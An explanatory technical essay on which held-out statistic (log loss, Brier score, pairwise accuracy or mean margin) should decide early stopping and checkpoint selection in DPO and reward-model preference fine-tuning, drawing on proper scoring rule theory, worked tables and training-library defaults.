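# Choosing the held-out statistic that decides when preference fine-tuning should stop

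## Preference training and the numbers computed on held-out comparisons

Preference fine-tuning comes late in the training of a language model, when the model can already write fluent text and, usually, imitate good answers. The data for this stage consists of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a judge preferred. Training adjusts the model to favour the preferred response in each pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves, which is much of the method's appeal.

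Preference fine-tuning can go on too long. Training passes over the same pairs several times, and at some point the model starts to learn accidental features of those particular pairs. Developers usually decide when to stop, and which saved copy of the model (checkpoint) to keep, by looking at a few numbers computed on held-out pairs, which are comparisons of the same kind kept out of training. The common ones are log loss, pairwise accuracy and mean margin. The Brier score, long used in weather forecasting, is a natural fourth. All four can be computed from a single list of numbers, one per held-out pair.

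### From a preference pair to a probability

*Preference fine-tuning*, a guide from Together AI, which sells fine-tuning as a service, includes a typical pair. A user asks about the rise of the Roman Empire. The preferred response covers the founding of the city in 753 BCE through the Punic Wars to Augustus, while the rejected one is a single sentence crediting military strength and strategic alliances. Neither response is false. The record includes only which response the judge preferred, not whether the judge found the choice easy.

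In the original procedure, a human labeller compares two of the model's own responses. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, most recent work instead takes its preferences from a strong language model.

To learn from such records, a model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is then

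exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one score per response. On a recorded pair, the margin m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, and the model gives probability σ(m) to the recorded preference. Training makes these probabilities as high as possible across the training pairs by minimizing the average of −log σ(m), which equals log(1 + exp(−m)). The loss on a pair approaches zero as the margin grows, and when the margin is very negative, the loss rises by roughly one for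 each further point the margin falls.

### DPO and the implicit reward

A reward model only scores responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, uses these scores to train a second model, the policy, which generates responses. Training maximises the policy's average reward minus beta times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model the policy started as. The constant beta controls how strongly training penalises this movement.

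Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this trade-off has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference's probability for each response and multiplies it by exp(r/beta), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

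r(x, y) = beta × log[p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] + beta × log Z(x),

where p is the policy's probability and p_ref the reference's. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels as soon as one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains, beta × log(p / p_ref), is the implicit reward. The margin of a pair is

m = beta × (change in log-probability of the preferred response − change in log-probability of the rejected one),

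with both changes measured from the reference. The DPO loss is the average of log(1 + exp(−m)), exactly as for a reward model.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 15. The gap is 20, the margin is 2, and the implied probability is 0.88. Now suppose training has instead lowered both, the preferred response by 10 and the rejected one by 30. The margin is still 2. This second pattern is not unusual. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used set of open-source training libraries, notes in its *DPO Trainer* documentation that the margin typically widens because the rejected response becomes less likely. A large margin is therefore no evidence that the policy has become more likely to write the preferred response.

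The gradient of the loss helps explain why long runs go wrong. Each pair's contribution is weighted by 1 − σ(m), the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. At the start, every pair has a weight of one half. Once a pair reaches a margin of 3, its weight is below 0.05, while a pair still at −3 has a weight above 0.95. Late in a run, then, much of the gradient comes from pairs the model still gets wrong, and some of those will be pairs where the judge's choice was close to random.

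Beta controls how far the policy moves from the reference during training. Together AI and Hugging Face both set it to 0.1 by default, and Together AI gives 0.05 to 0.9 as the useful range. According to Lambert, a large beta keeps the policy very close to the reference, while with a small one the policy can over-optimise, meaning that it keeps improving on the training objective while its responses get worse. Beta also determines how a log-probability gap converts into confidence. A probability of 90% requires a margin of about 2.2, which means a log-probability gap of 22 at a beta of 0.1 but only about 3 at a beta of 0.7. Changing beta in the formula after training would therefore change all the probabilities computed for the pairs, but not the text the policy writes or how it ranks each pair.

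DPO is one way to train on preferences. Lambert thinks it can produce a solid model, though not the best one. Developers still use it, and he lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models trained with it.

### Four statistics from one list

To evaluate a checkpoint, a developer runs the policy and the reference over the held-out pairs and records one margin per pair. The developer doesn't have to generate any new text, and needs to compute the reference's log-probabilities only once because the reference never changes. Each of the four statistics averages the same list of margins in a different way. The last column of the table shows their values for a toy set of four held-out pairs with margins of 2, 1, 0.2 and −0.5.

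| Statistic | Formula | Usual reading | Every margin 0 | Toy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | mean of log(1 + exp(−m)) | lower is better | 0.693 | 0.503 |
| Brier score | mean of (1 − σ(m))² | lower is better | 0.25 | 0.169 |
| Pairwise accuracy | share of pairs with m > 0 | higher is better | uninformative | 0.75 |
| Mean margin | mean of m | higher is better | 0 | 0.675 |

The column of zeros describes a DPO policy before its first update. If the user supplies no reference model, Hugging Face's trainer uses the initial policy as the reference, so the two agree on every response and all margins are exactly 0. The implied probability is then one half for every comparison, which makes the log loss log 2, or 0.693, and the Brier score 0.25. Accuracy is not meaningful at this point. Counting only margins above 0 gives an accuracy of 0%, and tiny rounding differences between the two models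 could change that to almost any value, so a low accuracy at step 0 is not a sign that the model prefers bad answers.

These starting values are a useful check on the set-up, but they hold only when the policy and reference begin as the same model. A reward model with a newly added output layer has no exact starting value, and neither does DPO without a reference, which Together AI offers as an option. Without a reference, the margin depends on the raw log-probabilities of the two responses, and a long response nearly always has a lower total than a short one. The margin for the Roman Empire pair, whose preferred answer is long, would very probably start well below zero.

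### Why this is a forecasting problem

For each held-out comparison, the model in effect assigns a probability that one response will win, which can then be scored against the judge's choice. This is like forecasting a 70% chance of rain, and meteorologists have spent decades working out how to score such forecasts. Log loss and the Brier score both belong to that tradition. They are proper scores, which means a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability.

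The analogy to forecasting is close to literal in the theory of DPO. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) treat each label as a random draw in which the first response wins with its Bradley-Terry probability. On this view, some of the loss is unavoidable. If the better response wins 70% of the time, a model that assigns it a probability of 0.7 on every pair is a perfect forecaster, but it still has an expected log loss of 0.61, a Brier score of 0.21 and an accuracy of 70%. No model can achieve a lower expected log loss on such pairs, even though 0.61 is only slightly below the 0.693 that comes from assigning both responses a probability of 0.5.

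When a model forecasts whether the first of two responses wins, the base rate is one half, whatever the prompts are about, because the order of the responses is arbitrary and can be shuffled. Weather scores, by contrast, have to be read against the local frequency of rain, since a forecaster in a dry town can look good by saying "no rain" every day. Data files usually store the preferred response in a fixed place, but this doesn't affect the forecast because the model scores each response separately. Swapping the two turns m into −m and σ(m) into 1 − σ(m), so the probability given to the actual winner stays the same. A forecaster with no information should therefore say 0.5 every time, which gives a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25. The untrained DPO policy has the same scores, so a checkpoint with a held-out log loss above 0.693 is a worse forecaster than the model was before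 training.

These statistics all use existing responses, but a developer ultimately wants a policy whose new responses win against those of other models. Barla and colleagues warn that validation loss is "only a loose proxy" for that.

### Ending the run and choosing the checkpoint

People often use "early stopping" to mean both deciding when to end a run and deciding which checkpoint to keep, though the two decisions can pick different steps. In an example from Together AI, a user asks for five epochs (passes over the training data), or 120 steps in all. The held-out loss is lowest at step 48. The next two evaluations show no improvement, so the service halts the job at step 72, keeps the step-48 checkpoint as the final model and refunds the 48 steps it didn't run.

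Ending a run early saves computing time, but the developer can't know whether later checkpoints would have been better. The loss might have started to fall again at step 90, for example. Choosing among saved checkpoints is reversible for as long as the files exist. A developer who finishes the planned run and then selects a checkpoint, which is called post-hoc checkpoint selection, can compute any statistic on any saved checkpoint and change their mind later. This requires enough computing time for the full run and enough disk space for the checkpoints.

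Hugging Face's DPO trainer by default lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over the planned length of the run, so at the halfway point it is still half its initial value. A run planned at half the length would have finished with the rate at zero and produced a different model from the halfway checkpoint. A developer who learns from one run that the best point was halfway may therefore get a better model from a second run on the shorter schedule than from the saved checkpoint.

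### What current tools log, and what they stop on

TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, logs three of the four statistics for DPO: the loss, the share of pairs with a positive margin (`rewards/accuracies`) and the mean margin (`rewards/margins`). It also logs the average log-probability of each side. For reward models, Hugging Face lists the loss, the accuracy, and the lowest, mean and highest reward. Together AI adds accuracy, KL divergence and the log-probabilities of each side to its standard training metrics. None of these lists includes the Brier score.

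By default, TRL's DPO trainer doesn't use any held-out statistic to decide when to stop. It runs for three epochs without evaluation and keeps the final model. To get the best checkpoint instead, a user has to turn on evaluation and `load_best_model_at_end`. Hugging Face's trainer then compares checkpoints by `loss` unless the user names another metric. With the standard DPO objective, `loss` is the held-out log loss, but it is a different quantity under most of the fourteen other objectives TRL offers.

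TRL ends a run early only if the user adds another component. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* explains that this component checks the chosen metric after each evaluation and stops training after a set number of consecutive evaluations without sufficient improvement. This number, called the "patience", was 2 in the 120-step job above. Together AI's early stopping is also off by default, and it too uses the validation loss. Where these tools select on anything by default, they use log loss, probably only because the training program computes it anyway.

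Other defaults limit which checkpoints are available. TRL saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. With 5,000 training pairs on a single processor, at the default batch size of 8, three epochs take 1,875 steps, so the run leaves checkpoints at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 and little else to choose from. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes a mode that saves disk space by keeping only the best checkpoint on one metric. This mode discards the checkpoints a developer would need to select on a different metric later.

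Selecting checkpoints by Brier score requires writing a custom metric. By default, Hugging Face's trainer treats higher values as better for any metric whose name does not end in "loss". Lower Brier scores are better, so a user who adds a metric called `brier` without changing this default will get back the checkpoint with the worst score.

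## What log loss, the Brier score, accuracy and margin each reward

The held-out statistic used to pick the best checkpoint determines which behaviour the selection favours. Log loss and the Brier score are proper scores, so they reward probabilities that match how often each response is preferred. Accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the preferred response higher. Mean margin keeps improving as the gap between the two responses' scores grows, even when the gap is exaggerated.

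### Proper scoring rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that people had argued for more than half a century about how to verify weather forecasts, partly because they couldn't agree on a scale of goodness. He proposed the squared-error score now named after him. Two years later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea of a proper score back at least to Good's paper, although the term apparently dates from 1968. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes how the theory grew during the 1970s, both as a tool for assessing forecasts and as a foundation for subjective probability.

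Suppose an event has true probability p and a forecaster states q. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever p is, no statement has a better expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper, such as one that gives every forecast a score of zero, may give the forecaster very little reason to be careful.

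### One uncertain pair under each statistic

Suppose judges would prefer response A to response B in a share p of judgements. Let m be the model's score for A minus its score for B, and let q = σ(m) be the probability the model gives to A. The held-out margin is m if the recorded preference is for A, which happens with probability p, and −m if it is for B.

The expected log loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope in q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the only minimum is at q = p. The expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only at q = p. Both rules are therefore strictly proper. Both are lowest at a margin of m = log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 0.85 when p is 0.7.

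Expected accuracy is p for any q above one half and 1 − p for any q below it. If A is more likely to win, stating 0.51 does as well as stating 0.99, so accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Whether it is proper at all depends on how one counts ties. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) counts a forecast of exactly one half as half an error. TRL gives no credit for a margin of 0, so a forecaster who thinks both responses are equally likely to win has a higher expected accuracy stating 0.51 than 0.5.

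If A wins with probability p and the model states a margin of m in its favor, the expected margin is pm − (1 − p)m = (2p − 1)m, which is linear in m and has no maximum. Mean margin is therefore an improper scoring rule, since the largest available margin scores best even when A wins only 51% of the time.

The mean probability given to the preferred response has the same fault, even though it can't exceed 1. Its expected value is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, which is again linear in q and highest at q = 1 whenever p is above one half. Gneiting and Raftery likewise note that the "linear score" for continuous quantities is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". The Brier score differs from this statistic only in squaring the shortfall from 1 before averaging.

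The table gives the expected value of each statistic for a pair that A wins 70% of the time.

| Margin for A | Probability for A | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy | Mean probability | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 (tie counts half) | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.658 | 0.233 | 0.70 | 0.520 | 0.08 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.34 |
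| 2 | 0.88 | 0.727 | 0.243 | 0.70 | 0.652 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.507 | 0.296 | 0.70 | 0.697 | 2.00 |

Log loss and the Brier score are best in the row where the model's probability matches the true frequency. The last two columns keep improving down to the bottom row, where the model assigns a probability near 1 to an outcome that fails to occur three times in ten.

In DPO, mean margin is easy to inflate by accident. Doubling beta in the evaluation formula doubles the mean margin without changing the policy. Further training that scales up every margin by the same factor also raises the mean, provided it was already positive. Mean margin is still worth logging as a measure of how far training has separated the chosen and rejected responses, but it shouldn't decide which checkpoint to keep.

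Some developers will prefer to report a percentage improvement over the untrained model. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Here, however, the skill score remains proper because the untrained model's score is a constant, and dividing a proper score by a constant keeps it proper.

### The cost of a confident mistake

Although log loss and the Brier score agree on the best forecast, they differ a great deal on how much a bad one costs. These are the penalties for single pairs, by the margin in favour of the response that the judge preferred:

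| Margin | Probability given to the preferred response | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.31 | 0.53 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0.91 | 1 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 6.00 | 0.995 | 1 |
| −12 | 0.000006 | 12.00 | 0.99999 | 1 |

The Brier penalty can't exceed 1 and is close to 1 at a margin of −3, while log loss has no upper limit. When the margin falls from −6 to −12, log loss doubles and the Brier penalty rises by about 0.005.

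This matters most when a few labels are wrong. Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 pairs, the model gives the better response a margin of 6 every time, and the judge mistakenly picked the worse response in ten of them. The log loss is 0.062. If further training raises all the margins to 12, the log loss nearly doubles to 0.120, and the whole increase comes from the ten bad labels. The Brier score stays at 0.010 and accuracy stays at 99%.

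By the end, the model is clearly worse at predicting labels. A margin of 6 implies that the judge will prefer the other response about once in 400 pairs, and a margin of 12 implies about once in 160,000, but the actual rate is once in 100. Log loss scores predictions of the recorded preference, including the judge's errors, so its rise is correct. But a developer who only wants to know which response is better can fairly object that the model still ranks the responses the same way, and that ten bad labels in a thousand shouldn't decide which checkpoint to keep.

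The Brier score's boundedness is also a drawback. If the ten labels were right and the model was wrong, the move from −6 to −12 means the model has become far more certain of ten bad answers, yet the Brier score would barely change. Neither statistic can distinguish a bad label from a bad model, so someone has to read the pairs to find out.

### Scores as sums of decisions

Two strictly proper rules can rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders. Properness guarantees only that the true probability gets the best expected score, so the rules can disagree about forecasters who both miss it. In the table for the 70% pair, an overconfident model that always predicts 0.88 has a worse log loss than a model that always predicts 0.50 (0.727 against 0.693) but a better Brier score (0.243 against 0.250).

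These statistics are easiest to explain through the decisions people make with a forecast. Suppose a company has a standard answer B and will switch to a new answer A only if the model gives A a probability above some threshold c. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) sets c to the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of one false positive and one false negative. If a bad switch (a false positive) costs four times as much as a missed improvement (a false negative), c is 0.8.

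One can score a forecast on this single decision, with a loss of c for switching when A turns out to be worse and 1 − c for failing to switch when A would have been better. Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these elementary losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extend the result to other kinds of forecast. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, this weighted-sum representation assumes that each decision-maker sets the optimal threshold for the losses they face.

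It takes one integral to recover the familiar scores. If A wins, a forecast of q leads to the wrong decision at every threshold above q, and each of those mistakes costs 1 − c. With weight w(c) on each threshold, the total penalty is

∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, taken from c = q to c = 1.

Weighting every threshold c by 2 gives the Brier score, (1 − q)². Weighting each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log loss, −log q. Accuracy puts all its weight on the threshold of one half, so it can't separate 0.51 from 0.99. Accuracy is enough if the model will only be used to pick the better of two responses and both kinds of error are equally bad. The log-loss weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99, so log loss depends far more than the Brier score on decisions that require near-certainty.

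The contrast is easier to see on the scale of margins. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) writes the representation over log-odds, which for a preference model means thresholds on the margin. If the two error costs add up to one, as they do above, the log-loss weight is flat, so a threshold at a margin of 8 counts as much as one at 0. The Brier weight forms a bell curve centred on 0. Half of that weight lies between margins of −1.1 and 1.1, and 90% between −2.9 and 2.9, so the Brier score mostly tests how the model handles close calls.

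This explains the reversal in the 70% example. The models that predict 0.88 and 0.50 lead to different decisions only at thresholds between those two numbers. The overconfident model leads to the better decision from 0.50 to 0.70, because A is likely enough to justify switching, and to the worse decision from 0.70 to 0.88. With equal weights, the gain over the lower range is 0.040 and the loss over the upper range is 0.033, so the Brier score favours the overconfident model. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds nearer 1, which changes the gain to 0.082 and the loss to 0.116, so it favours the other model.

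Real forecasters also produce such reversals. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four organisations' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency has a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its log loss is infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin, because log loss is infinite whenever a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. A preference model's log loss can't be infinite, since σ(m) is never exactly zero, but it can be large. At a beta of 0.1, a gap of 120 in log-probability is enough for a margin of −12, and long responses make large gaps possible.

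The quadratic and log scoring rules broadly agreed in two studies of human forecasters. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) examines five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions. Ranking the students by total quadratic score and by total log score gave a rank correlation of 0.991. In an older study of stock-price forecasts by 72 participants, the rank correlation for average scores was 0.864. This agreement is less reassuring for checkpoints, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are much more alike than a class of students, and the stopping decision depends on small differences among the best few.

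A developer can compare checkpoints without first choosing a scoring rule by plotting the average elementary loss against the threshold, which Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, that forecaster does better under every proper score, so the choice of rule doesn't matter. With the scaling that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, the height of the curve at one half is the error rate and the area under it is the Brier score. The curve can be drawn from the same held-out margins as the other statistics, with each pair entered in both orders because the choice of which response to call A is arbitrary. If the curves of two checkpoints cross, each checkpoint is better for decisions at the thresholds where its curve is lower.

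### The dispute between log loss and the Brier score

When no curve dominates, the developer needs a reason to prefer one rule. Statisticians and philosophers have argued about this for decades, but much of their argument concerns events with many possible outcomes. A held-out pair has only two, so several of the best-known points are no longer convincing.

The standard argument for log loss is locality, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to what happened, not on how the forecaster divided the rest among the other outcomes. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives an example in which a die is rolled only if a coin lands tails, and the coin lands heads. Two forecasters gave heads the same probability but disagreed about the die, and the Brier score still ranks one above the other. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that the logarithmic score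 is the only proper rule (up to scaling) that avoids this, and McCutcheon shows that their proof needs fewer assumptions than they made.

The theorem requires at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the probability given to the winner fixes the probability given to the loser, so every rule is local. Bickel notes that the quadratic and logarithmic rules then rank individual forecasts identically, and that their rankings differ only when scores are averaged over many pairs. Locality is therefore no reason to prefer log loss on preference data.

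A different, valid argument for log loss is that its total is the negative logarithm of the joint probability a model gave to the entire held-out record. The difference in total log loss between two checkpoints is therefore the log of a Bayes factor, the ratio of those joint probabilities. The Brier score has no such link to joint probability. For example, if one model gives the winners of two pairs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.3, both assign the joint outcome a probability of 0.09, so their log losses are equal. But the first model, which was confidently right once and confidently wrong once, has the better total Brier score, 0.82 against 0.98.

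McCutcheon adds that Brier rankings can depend on how the events are grouped. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in both New York and Tokyo, another gives 1/3 and 4/5, and it rains in both cities. The second forecaster does better if we score each city separately, but the first does better if we score the four possible combinations of weather. Log loss gives the same ranking either way. This is a defect in the Brier score as a general measure of accuracy, but I don't expect it to matter much to a developer, because a held-out pair is an obvious unit and nobody scores combinations of pairs.

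A gap of 0.01 in mean log loss over 1,000 pairs gives a Bayes factor of about 22,000. Even a factor this large compares only these two forecasters on this particular record, and a different sample of 1,000 pairs might well reverse such a small gap.

The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that log loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something very unlikely that then happens. He also thought log loss was too sensitive to differences among tiny probabilities, which forecasters rarely have good grounds for stating precisely. McCutcheon replies that even a one-in-a-trillion surprise adds only about 40 bits of loss (28 nats, the unit used here), and that confusing one tiny probability with another adds little loss on average because the event is so rare. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000 and the forecaster says 1 in 10 billion, the average excess loss is about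 0.0001 nats.

That reply works when surprises really are as rare as one in 100,000, but wrong labels are far more common. In the set with ten bad labels in 1,000, the log loss of the model with margins of 12 is 0.064 higher than that of a forecaster who says 0.99, and many stopping decisions depend on smaller differences. So Selten's objection is stronger for preference data than for the cases McCutcheon considers.

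Selten's other main argument is that the Brier score is symmetric. It is the only proper rule under which stating q when the truth is p adds the same expected loss as stating p when the truth is q. Under log loss, stating 0.9 for a 50% event adds 0.51 on average, while stating 0.5 for a 90% event adds 0.37. McCutcheon rejects the symmetry requirement, again with an example that depends on combining two events into four outcomes. The asymmetry of log loss could be useful for choosing a checkpoint, because long preference runs tend to become overconfident and log loss penalizes overconfidence more than an equal amount of caution.

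Dimitriadis and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score over another. That seems right in theory for two-outcome data, but in practice the choice depends on the extreme margins in the particular held-out set. If the labels are clean and someone will act on the model's confident claims, the large penalties in log loss measure something that matters. If a noticeable share of the labels is wrong, those penalties mostly measure how confident the model is on pairs the judge mislabeled.

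### DPO in Savage's theory

The theory of proper scores gives little support for validating with log loss just because DPO trains on it.

The statistician Leonard Savage described all proper scores in 1971 using convex curves over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Each score has its own curve, and the tangent at q determines the score for a forecast of q. If the true probability is p, the expected excess loss from forecasting q is the gap at p between the curve and that tangent. For the parabola t², the gap is (p − q)², the excess Brier score. For t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t), it is the KL divergence, the excess log loss. For accuracy, the curve consists of two straight lines meeting at one half, so all forecasts on the same side of one half share a tangent and receive the same score. Reid and Williamson's *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) connects these curves to the sum over thresholds, where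 the weight on each threshold is the curvature at that point.

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how closely DPO fits this scheme. Its KL penalty is the divergence associated with the log loss, and the sigmoid naturally pairs with that loss. Everything in DPO comes from one choice of convex curve, and they study what happens with other choices.

The cancellation that lets DPO drop the constant Z(x) holds for a whole family of penalties. The model of human choice need not be Bradley-Terry and can allow judges to abstain. For any loss that strictly falls as the margin grows, and any strictly increasing function from margins to probabilities, the paper's main theorem constructs a strictly proper loss that links the two. The training loss need not be convex. Log loss is required only in the penalty on the policy's distribution over responses, and only if that penalty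 treats each response separately. This follows from the same locality theorem as before, which applies because a policy chooses among a huge number of possible responses. The theorem does not apply to the loss on a pair.

For evaluation, though, the main theorem does not guarantee that every function meeting its condition gives a proper score. A proper loss has two parts, one for each outcome, and the theorem matches only one of them to the chosen function. Preference training applies that part to every recorded pair, whichever response won. The resulting score is still proper if the loss is symmetric, as log loss and the Brier score are, but otherwise it may not be. For example, minus the margin strictly falls as the margin grows, so it satisfies the theorem's condition, but its average over held-out pairs is the mean margin with its sign reversed, which is improper. A developer who wants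 a proper validation score therefore still has to do the expected-value calculation for that score.

In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with three versions of a non-convex loss and compared each with an exponential loss. Their win rates were 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0%, averaged over two runs with another language model as judge. These results suggest that non-convex losses can train a usable policy, but we can't tell from them whether such losses beat DPO's own loss, which was not in the comparison.

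A training loss needs a useful gradient on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. At a margin of −6, the slope of the log loss is almost 1 and that of the Brier score is 0.005, so a policy trained on the Brier score would learn almost nothing from such a pair. A validation score only has to rank finished checkpoints, and for that purpose a flat penalty for extreme errors may be an advantage. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) also argues against choosing the stopping point by the raw validation loss, because part of that loss is miscalibration that a developer can correct after training.

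The conversion from margins to probabilities has to match the training loss. With an exponential training loss, exp(−m), the best margin for a pair is half of log(p / (1 − p)), so the model's implied probability is σ(2m). Using the ordinary sigmoid, σ(m), would make a model with the best margins look underconfident. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss to train each margin towards a fixed target k. Its best margin is k(2p − 1), and the matching probability is (1 + m/k)/2. Developers can validly compare IPO checkpoints by log loss or the Brier score only after replacing σ(m) with that formula and dealing with any margins beyond ±k, for which the formula gives values outside the range from 0 to 1.

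## Why the statistics choose different checkpoints

A held-out score reflects both how well the model separates winning responses from losing ones and how closely its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. These two qualities often peak at different times during a training run. Log loss, the Brier score, accuracy and mean margin weight them differently, so each can be best at a different checkpoint in the same run.

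### Five checkpoints from one run

Suppose a developer saves five checkpoints. On every held-out pair, a given checkpoint assigns the same probability q to the response it ranks higher, and that response wins a fraction a of the time. Real checkpoints are more confident on some pairs than on others, but using a single confidence level simplifies the arithmetic.

| Checkpoint | Stated probability q | Accuracy a | Log loss | Brier score | Mean margin |
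|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.641 | 0.2245 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.611 | 0.2080 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.614 | 0.2045 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.899 | 0.2359 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.251 | 0.2647 | 2.11 |

At checkpoint 2, the log loss is −log 0.80 = 0.223 for a correct pick and −log 0.20 = 1.609 for a wrong one, so the average is 0.72 × 0.223 + 0.28 × 1.609 = 0.611. The average Brier score is 0.72 × 0.04 + 0.28 × 0.64 = 0.208. The margin favours the right response by 1.386 72% of the time and the wrong response by the same amount otherwise, so the average margin in favour of the right response is 0.61.

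Log loss is best at checkpoint 2, the Brier score at checkpoint 3, accuracy at checkpoint 4 and mean margin at checkpoint 5. The model starts very slightly underconfident and ends with 99% confidence but 73% accuracy. Its accuracy rises for most of the run and then falls slightly.

### Calibration error plus refinement error

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, reviews the early decompositions of the Brier score, crediting the first to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders in 1963 and the version most people use to Allan Murphy in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg extended the idea in 1982 to every proper score for yes-or-no events, which is all preference pairs require. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to any finite number of outcomes with a derivation of only a few lines.

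The two responses in each pair are randomly labeled A and B, with equal probability. f is the probability the model gives to A winning, and C is the share of pairs that A wins among those with that forecast. At checkpoint 2, f is either 0.80 or 0.20. C is 0.72 when f is 0.80 and 0.28 when f is 0.20.

Write s(f, C) for the expected score of stating f when A wins with probability C. A forecaster who stated C itself would score s(C, C), which Bröcker calls the entropy, e(C). The difference, d(f, C) = s(f, C) − e(C), is the penalty for stating f instead. Under a proper score it can't be negative. Each group of pairs therefore has an expected score of d(f, C) + e(C), and averaging over the groups gives

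expected score = average of d(f, C) + average of e(C).

The first average is the calibration error, the loss caused by wrong probabilities. The second is the refinement error, the loss that would remain if the model's probability were correct for every group.

Refinement error splits again. Let b be the overall frequency with which A wins. A forecaster who always stated b would have an expected score of s(b, C) = d(b, C) + e(C) in each group. This is linear in C, since it is just a weighted average of the score if A wins and the score if A loses. Its average over the groups is therefore s(b, b), or e(b). Rearranging gives

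refinement error = e(b) − average of d(b, C).

The first term is the uncertainty of the outcomes, and the second is the sharpness, which measures how far the groups' frequencies spread from the overall frequency. With b equal to one half, the two proper scores decompose as follows.

| Part | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | average of C log(C/f) + (1 − C) log((1 − C)/(1 − f)) | average of (f − C)² |
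| Refinement error | average of −C log C − (1 − C) log(1 − C) | average of C(1 − C) |
| Uncertainty | log 2 = 0.693 | 0.25 |
| Sharpness | 0.693 minus refinement error | average of (C − 0.5)² |

At checkpoint 2, the log loss of 0.611 is the sum of a calibration error of 0.018 and a refinement error of 0.593. The refinement error equals the uncertainty (0.693) minus the sharpness (0.100). The Brier score of 0.2080 splits the same way, into a calibration error of 0.0064 and a refinement error of 0.2016, which is an uncertainty of 0.25 minus a sharpness of 0.0484.

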